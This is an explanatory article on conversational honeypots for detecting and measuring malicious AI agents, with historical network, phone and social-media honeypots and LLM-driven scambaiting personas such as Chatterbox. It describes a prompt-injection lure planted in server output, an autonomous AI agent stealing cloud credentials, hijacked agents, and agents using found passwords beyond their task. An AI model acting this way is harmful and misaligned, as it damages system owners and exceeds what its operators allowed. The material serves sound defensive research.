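# Conversational honeypots as a method for measuring malicious AI agents in the wild

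## What a conversational honeypot is and what it could measure

A honeypot is a decoy system, account or person with no ordinary use, set up to observe whoever approaches it. A conversational honeypot also replies to its visitors over several turns, in human language or through the protocol of a computer service, so that the exchange itself provides evidence. Defenders have used honeypots against human hackers and their scripts since at least the 1980s. Since late 2024, researchers have also tried them on AI systems that break into computers with little or no human help, hoping to learn how many there are, what they do and what drives them.

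*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes one such decoy, which the research group Palisade ran for about three months. It looked like a badly protected Linux server. Someone who logged in and asked for the system's version, a routine first command, could get the version plus an extra line saying that there was a secret command and that its key was the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script ignores this line and runs its next command. A program built on a language model may read the line and enter the secret command with "Washington" at the end, and the server then asks for a poem about the visitor's purpose. Reworr and Volkov found eight possible AI agents among 8,130,731 attempts to interact with the decoy.

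The other case was a conversation, with no break-in. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer whom a team at UC San Diego created as a persona, an invented person for a honeypot to play. A language model wrote his side of the chat. A stranger on the social network Truth Social messaged Jason to say that his posts were interesting, and after five days proposed a move to WhatsApp. Selfies followed, then talk of meals and bedtimes, a link about bitcoin and, on day 12, pressure to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The researchers ended the chat after 28 days, by which time the scammer was claiming to be very worried about Jason. The scammer was presumably a person rather than an AI agent.

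### The premise behind every honeypot

Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, defined a honeypot as a resource whose "value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". Nobody has an ordinary reason to connect to it, so any contact is probably a probe, an attack or a break-in. This makes intruders easier to spot than on a working mail server, where their few connections are mixed in with thousands of legitimate ones. Spitzner roughly estimated that a honeypot produces a megabyte of logs a day where other systems produce a gigabyte, and ten alerts where they produce 10,000.

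*The Value of Honeypots*, a chapter by Spitzner published by InformIT, describes stray packets that reached a network of honeypots and appeared to come from several machines in Germany, each touching each decoy only once. On a busy network, nobody would have noticed them. Because the decoys received so little other traffic, an analyst could see that the packets were one covert survey of the network, most likely by one person with one computer posing as several. One person can also produce many sessions, or continuous visits to a decoy, so the number of sessions can't be taken as the number of attackers.

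A decoy can also be a piece of data. Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003), a companion paper to Spitzner's, gives the example of a bogus medical record under the name John F. Kennedy, which no hospital employee has any reason to open. Such decoys, now called canary tokens, are fake credentials or files that raise an alert when someone uses them. In April 2025 an intruder copied a batch of secret keys from the software company Grafana Labs and ran a program to check which ones worked. One was a fake key to an Amazon cloud account, and checking it set off the alarm, according to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025). The company's own staff had earlier set off some tokens simply by looking around, which supports the "probably" in Spitzner's premise.

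Spitzner sorted honeypots by how much they let a visitor do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a service. The free program Honeyd, for example, watches unused internet addresses and imitates whatever machine its owner has configured, but it usually returns an error message when a visitor does something the programmer did not foresee. A high-interaction honeypot is a real computer running real software, so it can capture behaviour that nobody thought to look for. One network of such machines recorded an intruder sending encoded commands over a protocol meant for voice traffic. These honeypots are also dangerous, because an intruder can use them to attack somebody else, so the owner has to control their outgoing traffic. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adds a middle category for honeypots with some real functions. It also reports that language models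 were introduced in the hope of making low-risk imitations as realistic as real machines, but that progress in real deployments has been incremental.

A real server can be highly interactive in Spitzner's sense without ever asking its visitor a question, in which case its log records only what the visitor happened to do. A decoy that can reply gives the researcher some control over the situation. The researcher can have it ask a question, withhold a password until the visitor has filled in a form, or claim to own the wrong sort of phone, and then compare how different visitors react.

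Conversation also keeps the other party engaged for longer, and some information only comes out late. In the San Diego project, scammers' cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts first appeared after a median of 70 messages or more. A decoy that stopped replying after a dozen would have recorded mostly small talk and very little about the fraud. *Honeyval* (2026), which presents a framework for testing web decoys, offers similar evidence for machine visitors. Most of the hacking agents in its tests sent significantly more requests to decoys run by a language model than to a decoy with fixed rules.

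### Agents and what they read

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained on example instructions and answers to follow instructions. By itself it only produces text. An AI agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools. The software around the model, called its harness, provides a task and a set of tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or the harness stops the loop. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and harness together. Anyone attacked by an agent likewise faces both together.

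The meaning of "harness" varies a little between sources. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for all of these. The wider sense suits the study of decoys, because a decoy encounters all the parts together.

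This loop lets a server communicate with its attacker. Whatever the server prints goes into the model's input, next to the operator's instructions, and the model takes in both as text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where an AI will read it, worded so that the AI treats it as an instruction. Criminals use it against other people's agents, and Palisade used it against attackers with its line about the first US president. The technique is becoming less effective as developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. Pasquini and colleagues designed their own decoys to work without it.

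Besides using a command line, AI agents commonly connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, one plug for many devices. Anybody can write an MCP server that offers tools to agents, including a fake one. The decoy that Pasquini and colleagues built appears to hand out keys and database passwords for a set of electrical substations as bait. To get them, an agent has to name its model and write some free text, which amounts to an interview conducted through the protocol.

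The defender still sees only the requests and commands that reach the decoy, not the operator's instructions, the model's reasoning or the attacker's own machine.

### One word, three kinds of work

Writers on AI use "honeypot" to mean three different things, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. One is a decoy for catching AI agents on the open internet, such as Palisade's server, which ran a modified version of an ordinary honeypot program and did not need its own LLM.

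Jason belongs to a separate line of work, in which an LLM imitates a victim or a server. The visitors can all be humans or simple scripts, and much of the research is about how convincing the imitation is and what it costs to run. Bridges and colleagues argue that the two lines of work should be combined. They reason that scripts are too crude to justify the expense of an LLM and skilled humans recognize the imitation, which leaves AI agents as the natural target.

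AI developers also use "honeypot" for laboratory tests that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by leaving a password where the model has been told not to look. The experimenter chooses the model and the temptation, runs the test many times because behaviour varies between runs, and can read the full transcript. If the model takes the password in three of a hundred runs, the experimenter can calculate a rate because the total number of runs is known. That rate describes that model in that situation, and doesn't measure how many people are running the model against real servers. *Honeyval* is also a laboratory study. Its decoys resemble those on the internet, but its attackers were test agents.

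### What makes an agent malicious

In the simplest case, a criminal runs the agent. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that tried to obtain cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

An attacker can also hijack an ordinary agent, either by planting instructions on a web page the agent reads or by stealing access to the platform it runs on. The security company Sekoia observed an attempt of the second kind on a decoy server running Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. An intruder stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. That agent was part of the decoy, but a hijacked agent could also visit a honeypot from the network of a legitimate company that doesn't know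 what its agent is doing.

Finally, an agent may break rules that its operator wanted it to follow, even with no attacker involved. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent finds a password in a neighbouring folder and uses it to finish the job. If the password is a canary token, it triggers the same alarm as it would if a thief had used it. Anthropic reports a similar but harmless case in which its model Opus 4.5, in a test about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, though its solution would have left the customer better off. It is debatable whether such an agent should be called "malicious", but it may do the same damage as an attacker to the owner of the system it enters.

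A fake server might log the same ten commands from all of these agents. The agents differ in who instructed them and what the instructions were, but a decoy rarely records either.

### Quantities and the evidence they need

A visitor to a honeypot raises three separate questions: whether it is an AI, whether it is malicious, and what its appearance implies about the wider population. The answer to the third also depends on which quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

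Showing that malicious AI agents exist in the wild takes the least evidence. One attacker that is undoubtedly an AI agent is enough, however unrepresentative the decoy. The conclusion then depends on the false positive rate, the share of non-AI visitors that the researcher labels as AI agents. With eight detections in 8.13 million attempts, one mistake per million attempts would account for all of them. The planted question guards well against mistaking scripts for AI agents, since scripts cannot answer it, but less well against mistaking curious humans, who can. Reworr's *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a plainer account of the same project, lists just one visitor that answered at machine speed and seven that only answered. That was thin evidence at the time, but cases like Perplexity's have since left little doubt that such agents exist.

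Counting malicious agents is much harder. In November 2026 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, scanned the internet for 15 software packages that let LLM agents carry out attacks, and found about 4,200 publicly visible installations on a single day. Over two weeks, its honeypots received traffic from just over 80 addresses running such software, according to Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). Neither figure is the number of malicious agents. Some installations belong to security teams testing their own networks, some may be idle, and a careful criminal would keep theirs hidden. The honeypot figure omits every agent that had no reason to visit them.

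The measured share of AI agents among attackers depends on what is counted. *Hunting for AI Hackers* puts AI agents at roughly 0.0001% of attacks, which divides a handful of visitors by millions of interaction attempts. A single password-guessing script can make thousands of attempts, so the share could be far higher if counted per visitor or per operator. Either way, it covers only what reached a few weakly protected servers.

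A biased sample can still measure a trend if the bias stays constant, which means using the same decoys, bait and detection rule each month. Sugue (2026), in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*, reports that Amazon's honeypot network, MadPot, recorded attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems rising from about 680,000 to 6.2 million within a year. These totals do not measure how many of the attempts came from AI agents.

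Conversation helps most in measuring behaviour, which requires long, detailed records more than many visitors. The bait a visitor takes is a clue to its aim. An intruder that ignores the fake salary files and opens the fake research plans may be looking for research, although an agent may simply be opening files in alphabetical order.

An agent's identity includes both its software and the people behind it. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, could name one attacker's model (DeepSeek) and harness (Hermes Agent) because the attacker had left logs and configuration files exposed. A defender with only a decoy has to infer the model and harness from the visitor's requests. Pasquini and colleagues picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time in their experiments. But any number of people can run the same model in the same harness,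 so identifying the operator takes other evidence, such as the payment accounts and phone numbers that scammers gave to Jason's fellow personas.

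## What earlier honeypots on networks, phone lines and social media showed

Before AI agents appeared, researchers could use honeypots to learn how particular attackers worked, but honeypots were a poor way to estimate how many attackers there were.

### Two intruders watched at length

In August 1986, an accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California, could not balance its books because somebody had added a user account without a billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Stoll, an astronomer, and his colleagues then found an intruder with full control of the machine. They let him stay connected and recorded his keystrokes with printers attached to the incoming lines. Over ten months, he tried to enter about 450 computers, most of them at military sites and defence contractors, and got into more than 30. He used unoriginal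 methods, such as trying factory-set or common account names and passwords, which worked on about 5% of the machines he tried.

The decoy was a handful of files on the laboratory's computer, which was in daily use and so was not itself a honeypot. The intruder never stayed connected long enough for telephone technicians to trace his call further than a particular German city, so the team wrote fake memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme, and set alarms on them. He spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary who existed only in those files to ask for classified information. Stoll concluded that this was attempted espionage, since the secretary's name must have reached the letter-writer from Germany.

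The bait gave much better evidence than the logs about who the intruder was and what he wanted. The logs showed that he sometimes used German passwords, and delays on the line suggested he was overseas, but the team made little of either clue at the time because they were convinced he was a student at Berkeley. Stoll suggested extending the method by planting games, financial data, academic gossip and military news, and classifying intruders by what they opened.

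Cheswick's *An Evening with Berferd* describes something closer to a conversational honeypot, with a person writing the replies. Cheswick had added fake services to the internet gateway at AT&T Bell Laboratories to see who would try them. In January 1991 somebody used an old flaw in mail software to ask for the machine's password file, and Cheswick sent him a bogus one. When the intruder returned on a Sunday evening, Cheswick played the part of the computer, reading each command and deciding what its result should be. To keep his story consistent, he decided as he went along that the machine was badly run, terribly slow and not entirely predictable, which excused most of his delays and mistakes. The intruder, nicknamed Berferd after an account he had attacked, kept going past midnight and then sent a command to erase every file. He came back from time to time for about a week, even while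 Cheswick was away at a conference and processing his commands only twice a day.

Cheswick's group then built the "Jail", a closed-off part of a real machine, and stocked it with tempting files. Berferd used it to attack a hundred or so other sites, and people at three of them noticed and got in touch. By then the group could recognize him by his typing speed, typing errors and the commands he used to look around. They were less successful at locating him. His calls came from the Netherlands, but a chart of his login times seemed to fit someone who slept at night on the US East Coast. Wietse Venema, of Eindhoven University, eventually identified him by tracking down the hacker group he belonged to.

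Each case gave a detailed, reliable account of one person's methods, but neither showed how common such people were. Who turned up also depended a lot on the machine. Cheswick thought his gateway attracted more probes than most because it was well known, and it was probed heavily when he first gave a talk about Berferd in January 1992. His colleague Steve Bellovin built a bait machine that never attracted anyone interesting. Cheswick decided that the Jail had not been worth the effort. He recommended instead using a throwaway machine with real security holes and a second computer on the same network to record the traffic.

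### Collecting attacks as a routine

The Honeynet Project, a volunteer organisation that Spitzner founded in 1999, did roughly what Cheswick had recommended. Its members put networks of real machines online, recorded the break-ins and published what they learned. Such networks are good for discoveries like the commands hidden in a voice protocol, described earlier. But somebody has to supervise each machine, which keeps their number small.

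Cowrie is much cheaper to run in bulk. Michel Oosterhof developed this free program from an older honeypot called Kippo. It imitates a server that people log into remotely, presents a fake file system and records what the visitor types. Palisade's decoy for AI agents was a modified Cowrie. Bridges and colleagues found that real-world honeypots mostly collect large volumes of crude automated attacks. These attacks are decent evidence of which passwords and commands current scripts use, but poor evidence of what skilled humans do. Bridges and colleagues cite experts who think a low-interaction decoy will probably never convince a skilled human.

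SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets* reports that by 2023 Amazon's MadPot honeypot network was recording more than 100 million interactions a day, and that about 500,000 of them, or about one in 200, went far enough for Amazon to class them as malicious. Spitzner's premise that any contact with a decoy is suspect still holds at this scale, but not every suspect contact can be counted as an attack, and the total depends on Amazon's threshold for calling an interaction malicious.

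MadPot has also caught some highly capable attackers. The Russian state hacking group Sandworm tried to exploit a flaw in WatchGuard security devices on a decoy, which recorded the commands it ran afterwards. Amazon matched the traces to an attempted break-in at one of its customers and warned that customer. A program that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon sent to a decoy contained a unique signature, which allowed Amazon to link activities that had looked unrelated. Honeypots can therefore catch more than amateurs, contrary to common belief, at least when the network looks like a huge number of ordinary targets. But these are successes that Amazon chose to publicise. An attacker who goes straight to one chosen company never touches a decoy, so Amazon can't use MadPot to count such attackers.

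### Telephone numbers as decoys

Telephone honeypots, whose decoys are numbers that belong to nobody, look better suited to counting because the researcher knows how many decoys there are. Even if the honeypot rejects every call, it can log the time, the number dialled and the number the caller displays.

Gupta, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Phoneypot*, used 39,696 phone numbers that earlier customers had given up because of unwanted calls. Every caller got a busy tone. In seven weeks of 2014, the numbers received about 1.3 million calls from 252,621 apparent sources. Calling patterns were enough to identify some kinds of caller. A telemarketer kept moving on to new numbers, while a debt collector rang the same few repeatedly. One toll-free number received about 1,500 calls in a day from two similar-looking numbers, almost exactly a minute apart, which Gupta and colleagues interpreted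 as an attempt to jam the line.

Gupta and colleagues also compared their log with complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. One fraudulent telemarketer, posing as a health insurance company, called the honeypot 4,266 times, while the FTC received 186 complaints about it. The honeypot received calls from some numbers before anyone had reported them. However, 93 of the 100 sources they classified as the busiest also appeared in the FTC's records. For large operations, then, the honeypot mainly gave earlier and fuller information about callers the public was reporting anyway.

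Callers can easily display false numbers, so the 252,621 sources can't be taken as a count of callers. *Who's Calling?* (Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues, 2020) grouped calls by their audio instead. The study ran up to 66,606 lines for 11 months, received 1,481,201 calls and recorded those that reached a few thousand of the lines. It compared the recordings using software made for identifying songs, because a caller can easily change numbers but will probably reuse the same message. Of 54,504 recordings with enough sound to compare, about 63% fell into 2,687 campaigns. The largest campaign included 6,055 calls and displayed a different number on nearly every one, so a list of blocked numbers would have stopped few of them.

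The method seems to have worked well. When the researchers applied it to another company's recordings and listened to 30 of the resulting groups, only two contained a call that didn't belong. They also found frauds that would have been hard to find from call records. One campaign impersonated the US Social Security Administration for most of a year, and two small ones, in Mandarin, impersonated the Chinese consulate. A campaign doesn't necessarily correspond to a single operator, because several operators can share a recording and one can use many.

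Call timing can also link callers. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, grouped displayed numbers that had called the same decoys within 24 hours of each other, then compared what the callers said. In the United States, messages within a group were about 1.4 times as similar as messages from different groups. The grouping did not use the audio, so this similarity suggests that many of the groups were real campaigns.

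Most of the calls that Prasad and colleagues recorded had too little sound to classify, and nearly half lasted less than a second. Some callers may only have been checking which numbers were in use. Others may have been using software that plays its message once it detects that a person has answered. The decoy played a recorded "Hello" and then went silent, which may not have been enough for such software to detect a person.

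The way a decoy answers can also change how many calls it gets. Prasad and colleagues rejected all calls to 3,000 lines for six weeks and then answered them for six weeks. The average went from 0.103 calls per line per day to 0.094, which is not a statistically significant change and doesn't support the popular belief that answering brings more calls. Altwlkany and colleagues saw calls fall sharply, sometimes to a tenth, when their decoys began to answer with a notice that the number was out of service and the call was being recorded. They suspect that the callers' software recognized a machine and stopped trying those numbers and neighbouring ones. Neither team ran answering and non-answering lines side by side for this comparison, so other changes over time could have contributed, but a tenfold drop is large enough to consider when designing a decoy that talks.

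### The same decoy in different places

All three teams measured unwanted calls to unused phone numbers, so their rates can be compared. The approximate rates below are in calls per number per day.

| Honeypot | Decoy numbers | Period | Calls per number per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 39,696, mostly US | 7 weeks, 2014 | 0.65 |
| Prasad and colleagues | up to 66,606, US | 11 months, 2019–20 | 0.12 |
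| Altwlkany and colleagues, US | about 12,000 | 254 days, 2025–26 | 2.7 |
| Altwlkany and colleagues, other countries | about 101,700 | 254 days, 2025–26 | 0.02 |

The three US figures differ by a factor of more than twenty. Growth in robocalls can't explain the gap between the last two studies, because the national estimate for 2025 quoted by Altwlkany and colleagues, an average of 2.56 billion a month, was only the highest since 2019. The honeypots' phone numbers had different histories, and the teams counted calls differently. Prasad and colleagues discarded repeat attempts within 30 seconds, while Altwlkany and colleagues discarded callers who appeared only once and switched their honeypot off for almost three months of the study period. Multiplying one of these rates by the number of telephones in the country would therefore give a national estimate that depended mostly on which honeypot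 the rate came from.

The contrast between countries is more trustworthy, since one team collected both figures in the same way. Over the whole period, US numbers received an average of 692.6 calls each and numbers elsewhere 4.25. But the order reverses if only numbers that received calls are counted. Fewer than a tenth of the foreign numbers ever received a call that the team kept, but those that did averaged 44.8, against 34.6 for the equivalent US numbers. (The US numbers were constantly replaced, so many more than 12,000 were used over the period.)

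The displayed caller numbers differed too. Only 119 of 573,823 appeared in calls to both US and foreign decoys. This doesn't prove that different people made the calls, because callers usually display a number from the country they are calling. But a honeypot with only US numbers would have recorded almost nothing that could be matched to the calls reaching Britain or Poland.

Differences within the United States were smaller. Gupta and colleagues found that numbers from blocks issued before 2004 received about 33 calls each and newer ones about 28, a statistically significant difference. They think the older numbers had more time to get onto callers' lists. They found no significant difference between states with many elderly residents and the rest, but the first group had only five states, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Prasad and colleagues found that numbers with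 a known history of abuse were called no more often than numbers without one, about once every nine days in both cases.

Prasad and colleagues did not advertise their phone numbers, and they warn that this may favour callers who dial at random over those who work from lists. *MobiPot*, a study of fraudulent calls and text messages to mobile phones, advertised its numbers in several ways. Advertising should bring in more of the callers who choose their targets, but the results then depend on where the researchers advertised.

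### Fake profiles on MySpace and Twitter

Social networks let researchers observe people who approach others. In *Social Honeypots*, Webb and Caverlee used decoy profiles on MySpace, then a popular social network, to produce what they describe as the first characterization of social spammers. They ran 51 generic profiles from October 2007 to January 2008 and collected 1,570 profiles that had sent the decoys unsolicited friend requests.

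The researchers later moved to Twitter, where their decoys automatically posted messages from a stock of 120,000 real tweets, as *Phony Twitter Profiles Aim to Outwit Spammers* describes. This made the decoys look like accounts in regular use. A program then examined whoever contacted them. Infopackets' *Twitter 'Honeypots' Lure 30,867 Spammers* reports that 61 decoys lured 30,867 spammers, or about 500 each.

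A friend request is weaker evidence of bad intent than a login to an unused server, because many harmless people contact strangers. The project therefore had human inspectors check the suspected spam. *Uncovering Social Spammers*, by Lee, Caverlee and Webb, combined the honeypots with machine learning, using confirmed spam profiles that had approached a decoy as examples for finding similar ones elsewhere on the network.

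Training software on these examples is probably the best use anyone made of a social honeypot, and it doesn't require knowing how many spammers there are. The 30,867 accounts could belong to far fewer spammers, because one person with a script can open thousands. Like the decoys, the software may miss spammers who pick their victims with care, because its examples come from spammers who contact generic strangers.

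### How attackers recognized decoys

Attackers can identify a honeypot from details that a real system would not have, which is called fingerprinting. Honeyd was carefully designed to disguise its network traffic, but researchers quickly found other inconsistencies, as Bridges and colleagues recount. Simple commands or the hardware address of a network card could expose a simulated machine. Later decoys were recognizable because they ran several unrelated databases on what was supposed to be a small household device, or had too little memory for the server they imitated. Others looked unused, with none of the files and applications that people leave behind.

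Default settings were the biggest weakness. Many people install a free honeypot program without changing it, so thousands of decoys give identical replies. Bridges and colleagues cite a study by Morishita and colleagues, who wrote 20 signatures for such replies and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Anyone who knows a program's signature can detect every unmodified copy. Scripts that look for common honeypots already exist, so even an automated attack can avoid these honeypots. Changing Cowrie's welcome messages, file system and services makes it considerably harder to detect, but someone has to do this for each decoy and keep doing it.

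Not every visitor checks whether a system is a decoy. Cheswick did not find his own Jail very convincing, but Berferd apparently attributed its oddities to a strange machine. Attackers with something to lose have more reason to be careful. Bridges and colleagues describe a general belief that such attackers try easy, known attacks before risking a new one on a system that might be a decoy. Over time, a honeypot may therefore collect more careless visitors and fewer careful ones. This makes trends hard to measure, because measuring them requires keeping the same decoy in place. If visits fall after a year, the log looks the same whether there are fewer attackers or attackers have learned to recognize the decoy.

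## Scambaiting and automated victims

The social honeypots recorded who approached them, but finding out what a stranger wants usually takes a reply. Volunteers called scambaiters have long replied by hand, posing as victims to waste a scammer's time or learn how the scam works. A scambaiter might answer a scam email, play along until the scammer asks for money, then agree to pay and ask where to send it. If the scambaiter then claims the payment failed, the scammer may offer a second account. In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) regard these accounts as the most useful thing to learn, because a scam needs somewhere to receive money and a bank can close an account once it knows the number.

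Many scambaiters publish videos of their exchanges, often as entertainment, which makes the recordings a skewed sample. Spokoyny and colleagues point to a study by Wood and colleagues that used transcripts of such videos and dealt almost entirely with short scams. A fraud completed in one phone call makes a better video than four weeks of messages about daily life. Scambaiters also have little reason to publish a call in which the scammer hung up after ten seconds. Researchers can therefore use the videos to learn the script of a fake technical support call, but not to estimate how often scammers see through a fake victim.

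The first automated scambaiters understood little or nothing of what scammers told them. Lenny, a chatbot for phone calls, waits until the caller pauses and then plays a recorded message (Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues, *Puppeteer*, 2025). Re:scam, which the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe launched in 2017, answered scam emails from fixed templates. Netsafe shut it down later that year without giving a reason, and has since relaunched it with a language model. According to Siadati and colleagues, the evidence that Re:scam worked consisted of anecdotes, the length of its conversations and the variety of its replies.

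Chen, Wang and Edwards ran a more careful experiment with email, summarised in *Honeypot LLM Creation of the Scam Conversation Corpus* (Eder, 2025). They compared replies from human-written templates with replies from GPT-Neo, an early language model they had trained further on scambaiters' letters and ordinary office email. They concluded that a better model might hold scammers' attention for longer, and recommended that future systems follow scammers across platforms and interpret the pictures they send. The system behind Jason, the fake software engineer described earlier, does both.

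### Chatterbox

The San Diego team called this system Chatterbox and gave it 37 personas, 17 men and 20 women, aged from their thirties to their seventies. The team combined common names with large US cities to avoid imitating a real person. A language model then invented a family, a career, finances and favourite television programmes for each persona, and these facts stayed fixed. The rules for behaviour required the personas to be lonely and trusting, write short messages with imperfect grammar and refuse to answer trivia questions, because a chatbot would answer them suspiciously well.

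Each persona had accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky. Software made the accounts look active by liking and reposting popular posts, following suggested accounts and, on Truth Social, joining groups. The personas never wrote to anyone first, but they followed back anyone who followed them, because some strangers could not have messaged them otherwise.

A human reviewer either ignored each new message or replied with a stock greeting such as "Hi, nice to meet you". If the stranger answered, the language model took over, but a person had to approve the first ten exchanges. After that the system could reply by itself, with a compulsory check after every ten further messages from the scammer. Random delays made the replies look less automatic.

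When playing a victim, OpenAI's models and Llama 3 often refused to reveal personal details or wrote long, unnatural replies, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The team instead used two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and later Kimi K2. In early trials, the model also answered "good morning" in the evening and ignored gaps of several days, until the software added the persona's local time to every message.

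The persona often feigned helplessness to draw out the scammer's accounts and payment methods. When a scammer proposed moving to another app, the persona first asked which apps the scammer used, then insisted on WhatsApp, with an excuse such as a full phone or a forgotten password. By then the scammer had often revealed accounts on several services. The persona also acted eager to invest but bad with technology, and when a payment method "didn't work", it asked for another. It refused to buy gift cards, which are harder to trace than bank or cryptocurrency transfers.

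Moving conversations to WhatsApp was awkward because each account requires a working phone number. The team had eight accounts for 37 personas, so personas with the same first name shared one. Alex Johnson and Alex Williams, for example, both appeared as "Alex". A persona never gave out its own number. It asked for the scammer's number and, after a human approved the move, sent the first message, so the system could link the new chat to the earlier conversation. If a scammer was already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp and invited the other to move there, the system halted the second conversation.

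In 20.1% of conversations, scammers also asked for a selfie to check that the victim was real. The team had prepared four for each persona by painting a synthetic face into a real amateur photograph and then generating the same face in other poses. Chatterbox sent selfies only on WhatsApp, after a person had approved the request, and met 83.7% of the requests made there. On other platforms, the persona made an excuse, such as a failed upload. Chatterbox could not make video calls or send voice messages.

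Chatterbox ran from 7 July to 25 August 2025, after a university review board approved the deception. In those seven weeks, 4,725 accounts contacted the personas, and the team engaged 568 of them. Conversations averaged 44.3 messages and 7.8 days, and the longest reached 487 messages over 46 days. These averages exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns. A few very long conversations raise the averages, and the median was only about 26 messages.

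In 63.4% of conversations the scammer asked to move to another platform, usually within the first couple of dozen messages, and about a third of conversations moved to WhatsApp. Those that moved had a median length of 73 messages if they started on Truth Social and 55 if they started on Bluesky, compared with about 20 for conversations that stayed on the original platform. Moving may have prolonged conversations, but scammers who were already committed were probably also more likely to move. Chatterbox did not randomize which conversations moved, so its data can't separate the two explanations.

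### How late the evidence arrives

The typical Chatterbox conversation lasted 26 messages, but payment details usually appeared only after 70 or more. Wagenseil, reporting on a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives a similar figure of about 60 exchanges before a scammer asks for money.

The 70-message figure probably understates how long scammers take to reveal an account, because it covers only those who did so before the conversation ended. It leaves out a scammer who would have revealed one at message 150 but lost interest at message 40. For the same reason, the records of a decoy that gives up early will overrepresent fast scams.

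Only 16.9% of the conversations contained any of the hard evidence of fraud the team was looking for, such as a web link, a payment account or an image with financial details. The share was 36.9% among conversations that moved to WhatsApp, which implies roughly 7% for the rest. When a conversation contained no such evidence, the team called the other person a scammer because of how the conversation went. That is a reasonable judgement about someone who contacts a lonely-looking stranger and soon wants to leave the platform, but it is less certain than one based on a cryptocurrency address.

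The small talk revealed some of the scammers' methods. A language model that sorted the transcripts by persuasion technique found attempts to be liked in 95.7% of them and urgency or scarcity in 6.7%, although its instructions required it to find at least one technique in every transcript. Some scammers adapted to the persona. One talked to a baseball fan from Baltimore about the Ravens, the city's football team. Others used "alaye", a codeword by which Nigerian scammers recognize each other and avoid wasting time. Chatterbox's persona replied that it wasn't familiar with the word. In most conversations, the scammer also asked a question to test whether the persona was real.

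### Other scams, other measures of success

Other researchers used automated victims on quicker scams. In *ScamChatBot*, Acharya, Sautter and colleagues (2024) asked for help on X, posing as people locked out of a social media account or cryptocurrency wallet, and chatted with the "support staff" who offered to recover it. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built LURE, a system that posed as a customer for sexual video chats on Telegram. Siadati and colleagues analysed five months of email from a company's scambaiting system. Eder, at TU Wien, collected conversations to train software that detects scams. Charnsethikul and colleagues tested their Puppeteer system on volunteers acting as scammers.

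| Study | Where the counterparts came from | What counted as success | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokoyny and colleagues | Strangers who messaged fake profiles | Long conversations that exposed tactics and accounts | Urgent scams, calls, languages other than English |
| Acharya and colleagues | Accounts that answered fake pleas for help | Payment details | Verified accounts; contact by phone, WhatsApp, Telegram or web form |
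| Siadati and colleagues | Email addresses that had sent scams | A bank account or similar detail | Scammers who don't use email |
| Yao and colleagues | Sellers in Telegram groups | A payment method | Any purchase, so any test of whether the seller cheats |
| Charnsethikul and colleagues | Paid volunteers | An address or phone number; passing as human | Real scammers |
| Eder | Mostly senders of publicly listed scam emails | Useful training data | Photos of the persona, calls, WhatsApp |

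The success rates of these systems depend heavily on whom the researchers counted. Siadati and colleagues report a disclosure rate of about 32%, but only among scammers who replied. Their system wrote first to 2,638 addresses, and fewer than half answered. Scammers disclosed an account in 466 conversations, or 17.7% of all addresses contacted. (The paper's counts don't quite agree, since 466 of the 1,285 conversations with a reply would be 36%.) About half of the silent addresses were already dead, so a low rate across all addresses may reflect the age of the list more than how convincing the fake victim was.

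LURE's success rate depends even more on which sellers are counted. Yao and colleagues found 120 suspected sellers and analysed 53, of whom 30 revealed a way to pay, and they report a success rate of 56.6%. The rate would be 25% if it included all 120 suspected sellers, or 79% if it included only the 38 who answered.

ScamChatBot's 19,001 posts attracted replies from 11,769 accounts, but the system messaged only 1,087 accounts, and 450 wrote back. Some of the remaining accounts did not accept direct messages, and others wanted to use a channel the system did not support, such as Google Forms (424 accounts). The 450 are therefore scammers who were willing to chat by email, Instagram or X, and those who collected victims' details through a form may have worked quite differently. Posts about cryptocurrency wallets also received replies more often than posts about social media accounts (48% versus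 11%).

### What a disclosed account proves

A disclosed payment method is weak evidence that the seller had not noticed the bot, although Yao and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. Sellers want to be paid, so they have reason to give payment details even to a customer who seems odd. In the ScamChatBot study, Acharya and colleagues read 45 of their conversations closely and found three in which the scammer became suspicious because the persona kept apologising that it couldn't send a screenshot. All three scammers still gave their payment details.

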